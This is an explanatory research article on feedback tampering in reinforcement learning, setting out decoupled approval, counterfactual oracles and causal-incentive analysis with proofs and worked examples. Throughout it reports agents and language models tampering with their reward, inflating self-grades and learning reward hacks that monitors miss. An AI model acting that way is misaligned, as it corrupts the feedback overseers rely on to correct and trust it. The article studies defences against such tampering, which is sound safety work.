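# Decoupled Approval, Current-Reward Optimization and Path-Specific Objectives Against Feedback Tampering

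## How training can reward an agent for influencing its own feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and giving it numerical scores for what it does. Over many rounds, the agent shifts toward whatever scored well. The scores may come from a reward program, a sensor, or a person filling in a rating form. If the agent's actions can affect that source, changing it may earn the agent a higher score than doing the task. Feedback tampering is this kind of influence on the process that produces the training feedback.

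A developer can try to secure the source of the feedback, or to detect tampering and punish it. Other designs leave the agent able to influence its feedback but train it so that this influence earns no reward. In decoupled approval, a supervisor judges an action other than the one the agent carries out. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent scores predicted futures with the current reward function, even if that function later changes. Path-specific objectives, from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), count only the effects that an action has along chosen causal paths. All three respond to the fact that ordinary training can reward an agent for influencing its own feedback, which is easy to miss because nobody intends it.

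### What the update rule reinforces

An agent's policy is the rule by which it acts. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it (in a neural network, the weights). At each step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of rewards from that step on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

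where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training looks for the $\theta$ with the highest expected return. In the policy-gradient methods that developers use on language models, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets them out, each update has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, w \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

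Moving $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient on the right makes the action just taken more likely. The score $w$ measures how well things went and is simply the return in the simplest case, while $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. The update makes the action more likely if $w$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is often the whole answer, and the reward is a single number from a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings.

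The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the learner needs only the reward value it receives. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* explains why. The probability of a whole run of states and actions is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) explains more generally that the estimator uses only sampled values and stays valid where the reward function is discontinuous.

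This is convenient because nobody can differentiate through a human rater, but it also means that an opaque scorer doesn't prevent training from rewarding influence over it. If an action makes the rater more generous, later rewards are higher, and the update multiplies the action's gradient by those higher rewards. Rewards that arrived before the action drop out on average, as OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves. So do later rewards that the action doesn't influence. The update still counts every later reward that the action influenced, by whatever means, and it has no term that separates a better result from a changed scorer.

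Suppose an agent can either work, for a true and displayed score of 1, or press a button that raises the displayed score by 10 while the work goes undone. Let $p$ be the probability of pressing the button, given by the logistic (S-shaped) function of a single parameter $\theta$. The expected displayed score is $10p + (1-p)$, and its gradient in $\theta$ is $9p(1-p)$. This is positive for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so training increases $p$ from any starting point in that range. But an agent that rarely presses the button learns to press it slowly, because the gradient is only about 0.09 when it presses once in a hundred tries, compared with 2.25 when it presses half the time.

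### A decision process with corrupt feedback

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. It assumes that the reward the agent receives is the true one. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption with their corrupt feedback Markov decision process.

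1. In state $S_t$ the agent carries out an action $A_t$ (the executed action) and submits a query $K_t$ to a supervisor, who may be a person or a program.
2. The supervisor answers with true feedback $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where $\delta$ is a feedback function that the agent's designer chooses.
3. The world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, which depends on the executed action.
4. The learner receives $\tilde D_{t+1}$, which a corruption function $c$ computes from the new state, the query and the true feedback.

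Corruption is the difference between the feedback the supervisor gave, $D_{t+1}$, and the feedback the agent received, $\tilde D_{t+1}$. The agent can influence the feedback through the state $S_{t+1}$, which its own action helped bring about. A separate true reward $r(S_t, A_t)$ describes the intended task, and the experimenter uses it only to evaluate the agent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is the executed action and the feedback is the reward. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, work out what such an agent optimizes when the feedback is approval, meaning a supervisor's score that already takes an action's expected later consequences into account. They assume that corruption adds some amount $c_{S_{t+1}}$ to the score, and that training uses only each action's own immediate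 score. The best policy then picks the action with the largest

$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right],$$

the true approval plus whatever corruption the action can be expected to cause. If corruption can be much larger than approval, the first term hardly matters.

REALab is a simulated 3D world built on this model. The agent's task is to collect apples, and its feedback depends on the distance between two blocks, which it can push or carry like any other object. An agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. But in several experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to tune how far from the blocks the agent started, because an agent that started too far away never discovered that moving them increased its reward. An agent that doesn't tamper with its feedback in a test may therefore just not have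 discovered that doing so is rewarded.

Language models have shown a weaker form of the same behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained on increasingly gameable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. The sequence of training tasks was artificial, and the models did this in fewer than 1% of held-out cases.

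### Tampering and badly written rewards

Current work often treats tampering as a kind of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering as one of six kinds. It is worth distinguishing tampering from other reward hacking because the remedies differ. In most reward hacking, the agent exploits a badly designed reward and collects exactly what the rules promise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this gaming and excludes it from tampering, which it defines as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself.

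Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming, which exploits inaccurate feedback, from tampering, which exploits insecure feedback. Feedback is accurate if what the supervisor supplies represents what the designer wants, and secure if it reaches the learner unaltered. In one of their examples, an AI manages an economy and earns reward for good figures on unemployment, inflation and output. It is gaming if it sacrifices something that the list of indicators leaves out, and a better list would help. It is tampering if it alters the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. A longer list would not prevent this, because the AI could alter the surveys behind the added indicators too.

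The distinction is less clear in practice. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to maintain the feedback mechanism, but they can measure how much corruption occurred.

### Three routes from influence to reward

**An action can corrupt its own score.** *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) has a language model write an answer and grade it between 0 and 1, with the grade as its reward. Nonsense graded 1 earns more than an imperfect answer graded honestly, so training rewards inflated grades, and the experiments produced them. An agent needs no foresight to tamper in this way. One REALab agent, which maximized a supervisor's advice one step at a time, gathered apples properly while it was some way from the blocks that conveyed the advice. When it came close enough to change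 the reading with a single move, it picked up a block.

**An action corrupts scores later in the episode** (one run of the task from start to finish). Suppose a personal assistant learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If it steers the user toward addictive games, the user's wishes become more predictable and easier to satisfy, and later ratings go up. The first such suggestion may score poorly, but training can still reward it because the return includes all the later scores. How long the corruption lasts matters a good deal. In REALab, pushing one of the two blocks spoils only the current reading, because the next score resets its position. Pushing the other shifts every reading from then on. Myopic optimization, which trains each action only on its own immediate score, removes the credit for these delayed gains, but it doesn't stop an action from corrupting that immediate score.

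**An agent's actions can change the data, the reward model or the rater that shapes its later training.** For example, a recommendation system shows posts that shift its readers' opinions, the company retrains its model of readers' tastes on the resulting clicks, and the new model scores the system's next recommendations. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) write the reward as $R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$, where $M$ is a model fitted to all the feedback data so far and $S_i$ is the current state. Since people give that feedback in response to the agent's past behaviour, every earlier action can affect the current reward. Whether the policy gradient includes this influence depends on how far the return extends. If the episode ends before the retraining, the update for that episode contains no term for the retraining's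 effects.

### A graphical test for the incentive

Whether a given set-up rewards influence on the scorer is a question about cause and effect, and one can often answer it from a drawing. A causal influence diagram is a graph, without loops, that has separate nodes for the agent's decisions, for its objective and for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing may directly affect another, except that an arrow into a decision marks what the agent knows when it decides. The smallest useful diagram for tampering has an action $A$, a task state $S$, a scorer $F$ and a reward $R$, joined by two chains:

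$$A \to S \to R \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \to F \to R.$$

The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the chain through the state. The chain through the scorer is the tampering.

A control incentive is a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises the objective. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) stress in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the variable must affect the objective and the agent must be able to influence the variable. Their example is a lecturer who cares about students' test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there can be a control incentive on attendance. There is none on student illness, which also affects the results, because the decision cannot change it. An older definition did not require the agent to be able to influence the variable, so by that definition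 a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this exact. Let $U$ be the objective, $X$ the variable in question and $d$ some alternative decision. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the value the objective would have if $X$ were as it would be under $d$, while everything else followed from the decision actually taken. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy and for some such $d$,

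$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \text{what the agent knows}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \text{what the agent knows}\right].$$

The agent has an incentive to influence the scorer if the same work would receive a different expected reward with the scorer in the state that some other action would have left it in.

Their theorem shows that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the objective, so the test needs no numbers. If there is no path from the decision to $X$, changing the decision doesn't change $X$. If there is no path from $X$ to the objective, changing $X$ doesn't change the objective. In both cases the two expectations are equal. Conversely, they show that whenever the path exists, one can choose functions and probabilities for the diagram that produce the incentive.

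The incentive requires a path, whatever the quantities involved and however capable the agent, but a path only makes the incentive possible and doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the reward program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing the scorer, even though the arrow from action to scorer is still there.

The test is only as accurate as the diagram, and it will miss an incentive if the designer leaves out an arrow that the incentive depends on. It also cannot compare the strength of two incentives. An agent with no incentive to influence the scorer may still damage it by accident, as a cleaning robot might knock over a sensor while crossing the room.

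### Guarding, punishing and cutting the path

Guarding the scorer means using physical or software barriers to remove the arrow from action to scorer in the small diagram. This works well when the task and the scorer are largely separate. In a simulated game, the reward signal lies outside the game world, and in a robotics laboratory, the computer that calculates rewards can be in another room. It works much less well when the scorer is a person the agent has to talk to to do its job, because the agent can influence the person through the same conversation it needs for the work.

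Punishing detected tampering leaves both arrows in place and adds a penalty. If tampering gains the agent $g$, and a detector catches it with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $L$, the agent still gains on average from tampering whenever $g > qL$. If the detector never catches some form of tampering, $q$ is zero for that form and no penalty is large enough to deter it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows this pattern in experiments with language models, where penalties prevented the reward hacks that the monitor detected, but the models still learned the ones it missed. The detector's verdict is also feedback, so the agent may be able to influence it too.

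Cutting the path changes what the agent's objective depends on without limiting what the agent can do. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that is rewarded for clicks, where there is a path from posts to the user's opinions to clicks. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender can still sway opinions, but doing so no longer changes its reward, and it is still rewarded for choosing posts that the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before being influenced. If the developer trains the model on clicks from users already swayed by earlier posts, that influence affects the reward again through the training data.

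This approach is attractive because nobody has to recognize tampering when it happens. Uesato and colleagues argue that a method that relies on the evaluator's disapproval may fail once the policy finds a form of tampering the evaluator does not notice, and that a method that removes the incentive to tamper does not have this weakness. They still regard the two kinds of method as complementary.

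## Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one carried out

Decoupled approval addresses a problem that myopic optimization does not solve, which is that an action can corrupt its own immediate score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and asks its supervisor to score the other. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about. If the executed action inflates the score, the inflation goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average it favours no action over another.

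### Earlier ways of separating actions from feedback

The idea of rating actions the agent has not taken goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, on which Uesato and colleagues build. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that flattering the overseer would raise every rating by 0.2, but that under the same conditions honest work always rates 0.1 higher than flattery. An agent that compares the scores it would receive after acting will flatter, because 0.2 is more than 0.1. An approval-directed agent compares both ratings with the overseer in the same state, flattered or not, so it chooses honest work.

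Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar idea in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to address a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot gets readings about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing contradicts them. Under what they call decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of the reward in some randomly drawn state $s'$, or a blank if $s'$ is not observable from $s$. The robot could then learn the shower's true reward while standing in the kitchen.

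Decoupled feedback can reveal true rewards that ordinary feedback leaves uncertain. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state corrupts the readings taken there. An ordinary agent, which reads each state's reward only from that state, gets 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, with one faulty reading. A decoupled agent can read both states' rewards from either state. If it reads 0 and 1 from both, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

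More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. This requires each state's reward to be observable either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, so that a majority vote is always right. The proof relies on the agent moving at random until it has made every observation, and the bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with the distance between states. The proof therefore shows that learning is possible but does not provide a practical algorithm.

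Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied a similar separation to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Their worry was that an oracle might choose its answers for their effect on the people who read them. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event $E$, called an erasure, occurs with some small probability each time the oracle answers. After an erasure nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. If $F$ is the quantity asked about and $o$ is the answer, the reward is

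$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$; minus the squared error is one such rule. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, its expectation of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer.

One test of the counterfactual oracle used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was going to earn 6 and the oracle publicly predicted 6, it earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. An oracle scored on its published predictions would have done best to announce 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that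 forecast would make it come true. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this. Its drawbacks are that it predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction, and that it learns only from the few answers nobody sees.

In the causal influence diagrams of the previous section, this design removes the path from the answer through the actual world to the reward. Everitt and colleagues draw it with a twin network, a graph with one copy of the world as it is and another as it would have been if nobody had read the answer. Only the second copy leads to the reward. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the design with a fairly ordinary way of training a predictor while it is in use. Christiano likewise argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the analysis of such schemes applies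 more or less directly to the supervised learning systems that people are likely to build.

Decoupled approval falls between these proposals. Feedback on random states, as in the 2017 scheme, may tell the agent about situations it never meets. Uesato and colleagues instead ask for feedback on an action in the agent's current state, but draw that action separately from the one the agent carries out. They motivate this with an impractical ideal in which the agent describes each action to its supervisor and waits for a score before carrying it out. An action can't corrupt a score that the learner already has, but a supervisor would have to be present at every step. Drawing the queried action separately has a similar effect, because queries about tampering are then no more likely to coincide with tampering than any other query. It also lets the supervisor answer later.

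### The policy-gradient algorithm

The corrupt feedback model of Kumar and colleagues already lets an agent request feedback on hypothetical actions, so decoupled approval can be used without extending the model. The algorithm starts with the policy $\pi_\theta$ at $\theta_0 = 0$ and repeats these steps.

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action to execute, $a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, and independently draw a query action, $k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$.
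3. Carry out $a$. The world moves to a new state $s'$, which depends on $s$ and $a$.
4. Send $k$ to the supervisor, whose true approval is $\delta(s,k)$. The learner receives $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$, which the new state may have corrupted.
5. Update the policy on the query alone:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

Setting $k = a$ in step 2 would give the ordinary policy gradient with approval as the reward. The executed action influences the update only through its effect on $\tilde d$. The update does not sum over later scores, because approval is meant to account for later consequences already.

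The two draws may produce the same action, and the algorithm has to allow this. If the programmer forced them to differ, the query would depend on the executed action, and the proof below would fail.

Decoupled approval also changes the supervisor's job. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a personal assistant that could rewrite the file holding its satisfaction ratings. When the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the supervisor only has to notice that this wouldn't make it a better assistant, and needn't realize that it would also corrupt the training. It is harder for the supervisor to judge the query action without seeing what it leads to, since nobody carries it out.

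### Why some assumption about corruption is unavoidable

If the corruption replaced every score with the same constant, the learner would receive no information about approval and no algorithm could help. Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards between 0 and 1. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects over $t$ steps than the best policy for that environment. If any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

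The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Let $\dot R(s)$ be the true reward in state $s$, and let $C_s$ be the function that turns it into the observed reward. Define

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

The mirror image reverses the true rewards, and its corruption reverses them back before applying the original corruption. The observed reward is therefore the same in both environments, $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, so the agent behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ in the original environment, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror image.

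Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true totals any policy can reach in the first environment. The highest total in the mirror image is $t - m$. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the first environment and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. The largest regret any policy could have in the first environment is $M - m$, and choosing the environment where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem.

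For the house robot, this means that the shower reading may be corrupt and the reading for baking cakes correct, or the other way round, and no amount of experience will show which. Everitt and colleagues note that even with decoupled feedback, an agent could not tell a world without corruption from one in which every state corrupts its readings in the same way. They also construct environments in which an ordinary agent knows that only a few states are corrupt but still does nearly as badly as possible in the long run, even if it treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones.

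Uesato and colleagues assume instead that corruption is additive and does not depend on the query:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

Each state $s'$ adds a fixed amount $c_{s'}$ to the feedback, regardless of what the agent asked about. A button that raises every score by 10 fits this assumption.

Unlike the majority vote, this assumption allows every state to be corrupt, by any amount. The difference between two queries' scores in the same state does not change, and the learner needs only that difference to rank them. The assumption also excludes the mirror images in the impossibility proof, because a corruption that reverses the scale does not add a fixed amount. Its authors consider it too strong for many real settings. In particular, it fails if an action raises the score only for queries about that same action.

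### The proof that corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the average update in any state is exactly what it would be without corruption. Fix the state $s$ and the parameters $\theta$. Substituting the assumption into the update and leaving out the step size gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right].$$

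The first term on the right contains only true approval. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the executed action $a$ and on chance events in the world, while the gradient depends on the query $k$. Since the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right].$$

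The last factor is zero for any policy, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

So the corruption term vanishes, however large $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]$ is. The remaining term is the uncorrupted update, because the queried action is sampled from the same policy as the executed action.

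The second step fails if the query is the executed action. The corruption and the gradient then depend on the same sampled action, and on average their product pushes the policy toward the actions that cause the most corruption.

The assumption is sufficient for this argument but not strictly necessary. Take the assistant that can rewrite its ratings file, and suppose the rewritten file shows a maximum score $L$ for any query. This is not additive, because the amount added is $L - \delta(s,k)$, which depends on the query. If the assistant rewrites the file with probability $p$, the average update is

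$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] + p\,L \cdot 0.$$

That is the correct update multiplied by $1-p$. Learning slows as rewriting becomes more common and stops only if the assistant always rewrites the file.

### What the result guarantees

A correct average update does not guarantee how the agent ends up behaving, so Uesato and colleagues define two properties that an algorithm may have.

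An algorithm has aligned update incentives if its average update never lowers expected approval in the state where the agent made it. Write $\bar R(\theta)$ for the expected approval of an action drawn from $\pi_\theta$ in state $s$, and $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ for the average of the parameters after the update. The condition is

$$\bar R(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \geq \bar R(\theta_t) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and step } t.$$

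An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if, with probability 1, its policies settle on one that chooses a most-approved action in every state.

The equality of the average updates holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network. The other results are narrower. A gradient points toward improvement only nearby, so a large step can overshoot and lower approval, with or without corruption. Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives for a special family, in which the policy mixes two fixed policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and learns only the weight $\sigma(z)$ on the first, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The average change in $z$ is then proportional to

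$$\sigma'(z)\left[\bar R(\pi_1) - \bar R(\pi_2)\right].$$

Since $\sigma'(z)$ is always positive, the weight moves toward whichever policy has the higher approval, and no step in that direction can be too large.

The policy-gradient version converges to the best policy if expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, because a concave function has no local maxima below the global one. Expected approval is usually not concave when the policy is a neural network. The guarantee is then at most that the gradient shrinks to zero, which can also happen at a mediocre policy.

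These statements are also about training, and the agent still carries out the actions it samples. Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that if the agent tries a tampering action while exploring, decoupling only prevents training from reinforcing it. This is probably good enough if each such action does little harm and the environment recovers, as it does in experiments that reset after every episode. It doesn't help if a single action permanently rewrites the code that computes the reward. Shah adds that a more advanced system might reason about its actions before choosing them, in which case removing the incentive to tamper could prevent even the first attempt.

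### A worked example with two actions

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that chooses between a good action, with approval 1, and a tampering action, with approval 0. Carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. The agent tampers with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\theta$ is the tampering logit. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for the tampering action and $-p$ for the good one.

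With coupled approval, the agent asks for feedback on the action it carries out. Tampering scores 10 and the good action scores 1, as in the previous section's button example, so the expected gradient is again $9p(1-p)$, or $+2.25$ at $p = 0.5$.

With decoupled approval, a query about tampering brings an average score of $10p$, and a query about the good action brings $1 + 10p$. The good action is always ahead by 1. The expected gradient is $-p(1-p)$, which is $-0.25$ at $p = 0.5$. At that value the four combinations of executed and query action are equally likely:

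| Executed action | Query action | Feedback received | Gradient sample | Gradient sample with baseline 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | −0.5 | +2.25 |
| good | tampering | 0 | 0 | −2.75 |
| tampering | good | 11 | −5.5 | −2.75 |
| tampering | tampering | 10 | +5 | +2.25 |
| average | | 5.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Coupled approval uses only the two rows where the actions match, and these average $+2.25$. The other two rows correct this. When the agent tampers but asks about the good action, the extra 10 goes to the good action.

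In the last column, the learner subtracts a baseline, here the average feedback of 5.5, from the feedback before each update. Developers do this to reduce noise. It leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that the corruption cancels.

Even with the baseline, each sample lies 2.5 above or below the mean of $-0.25$, so the standard deviation is 2.5, ten times the size of the mean. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so it takes about 100 samples to bring it down to 0.25, the size of the mean, and 400 to bring it down to half that.

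All of this noise comes from the corruption. Without it, a baseline of 0.5 would make every sample exactly $-0.25$. Coupled approval with the 5.5 baseline also has no noise, but every sample is $+2.25$, which is in the wrong direction. In general, if tampering adds $L$ to the feedback and the approvals differ by 1, the decoupled learner needs about $L^2$ samples to reach the same point, or about 10,000 for a corruption of 100. The ratio of noise to mean doesn't improve as the agent learns to tamper less, because the noise from the corruption, $10p(1-p)$, shrinks in proportion to the mean, $p(1-p)$.

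The baseline can also depend on the executed action without biasing the update, because the query is independent of that action. In this example, a learner could subtract the average feedback for each executed action, 0.5 after the good action and 10.5 after tampering, and every sample would again be $-0.25$. A real learner would have to estimate those averages, and some noise would remain if the corruption varied for the same executed action.

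Uesato and colleagues ran the policy-gradient version on this problem 100 times from random starting points. Decoupled approval favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 95% of runs, and coupled approval did so in none. The failures came from starting points where the agent hardly ever drew the good action and so had little chance to ask about it. They also generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the possible corruption was larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. Decoupled approval succeeded in all 1,000 environments and coupled approval in 35% of them. Every environment satisfied the additive assumption, so the result confirms that the mathematics works with finite data but doesn't show what happens when the assumption fails.

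### Q-learning and the changing policy

Q-learning is an older alternative to policy gradients. The learner keeps a table of values $Q(s,k)$, here its running estimates of the approval for each action in each state. It usually picks the action with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random. It seems that decoupling should carry over directly: draw the executed and query actions separately, and move the query's value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the feedback,

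$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d.$$

But on the two-action problem, Uesato and colleagues found that this simple version often learns to tamper.

The two draws are independent given the current policy, but the same policy governs both, and it changes during training. When the agent favours tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Over the whole of training, queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with the extra 10, even though they never cause it. This is confounding, in which two things move together because of a common cause.

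If the agent spends half its time with a tampering probability of 0.9 and the other half with 0.1, the average feedback is as follows.

| | Query about the good action | Query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| while tampering with probability 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| while tampering with probability 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| average over all queries made | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| average with both periods weighted equally | 6 | 5 |

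The good action scores 1 higher than tampering in each period. But nine-tenths of the queries about tampering come from the period when scores are inflated, and nine-tenths of the queries about the good action come from the period when they are not. A learner that averages its feedback therefore rates tampering higher.

In the runs, this made the agent cycle between tampering and the good action. While the agent tampered, its few queries about the good action returned high scores, so the good action's value slowly rose. Once that value exceeded the value of tampering, the agent switched to the good action and the extra 10 disappeared. Most queries were now about the good action and returned a score of about 1, so its value dropped suddenly. The agent now rarely asked about tampering, so the value of tampering stayed high and the agent went back to it.

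The remedy is an importance weight, which makes the step larger for queries that the agent was unlikely to make. If $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability of the query and $M_t(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ so far, the step size is

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M_t(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a small constant. An action that the agent asks about a tenth as often now moves ten times as far each time. Averaged over the choice of query, every action in a state has the same step size, $\beta = \alpha_{\text{init}}/M_t(s)$, and the expected change in its value is

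$$\beta\left(\delta(s,k) - Q(s,k) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\right).$$

The corruption term is the same for every query, so it raises or lowers all the values together and leaves the differences between them alone. Uesato and colleagues prove that these differences converge, with probability 1, to the true differences in approval:

$$Q(s,k) - Q(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k').$$

The Q-learning version ends up ranking actions correctly even if their values are wrong, and the agent needs only the ranking to choose a most-approved action. This version therefore has aligned convergence incentives. The proof adapts a standard one for ordinary Q-learning. It requires a finite table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it does not cover the neural networks in the 3D experiments. It also requires the step sizes for each state to add up to infinity, which happens only if the agent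 keeps returning to that state, so it does not cover tampering that the agent cannot undo.

The weights would become unmanageably large if some query were almost never made, so the algorithm keeps a minimum rate of random queries while making random executed actions steadily rarer. A small advantage of separating queries from executed actions is that the agent can keep asking about tampering long after it has almost stopped trying it.

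The policy-gradient version needs no added weights, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the gradient of $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ divided by $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which already gives rare queries more weight. This version also keeps no running average of feedback from earlier policies.

Uesato and colleagues compared the Q-learning variants over 100 runs each, with random initial values. The good action had the higher value more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the weights, 15% of runs without them, and no runs with coupled approval. The unweighted version did better when tampering started with the lower value, because an agent that rarely tampers rarely creates the misleading correlation. With coupled approval, the agent learned to tamper even when tampering started with the lower value.

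The failure of the unweighted version also shows a limit of causal diagrams. In a diagram of a single step, no path runs from the query to the corruption, so the graphical test detects no incentive to ask about tampering. The algorithm learned to tamper anyway, through a correlation that built up over many steps. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one has to analyse the learning algorithm as well as the objective it is supposed to optimize.

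## How decoupled approval performed, and the tampering it does not stop

The proof that corruption cancels applies to tampering that adds the same amount to every score, and the convergence results do not extend to neural networks. To test the method on neural networks anyway, Uesato and colleagues trained agents in REALab, the simulated 3D world where feedback comes from blocks that an agent can push. The decoupled agents tampered far less than an ordinary agent and did the task nearly as well as an agent with secure rewards. However, most of the improvement came from myopic optimization, and moving a block is close to the kind of corruption that decoupling cancels. Decoupling protects much less against tampering that raises the scores of only some actions.

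### Apples, blocks and a simulated supervisor

In REALab, a register is a pair of blocks that stores a number. A decoupled agent's query to the supervisor, like the supervisor's feedback, passes through a register, so the agent can alter both.

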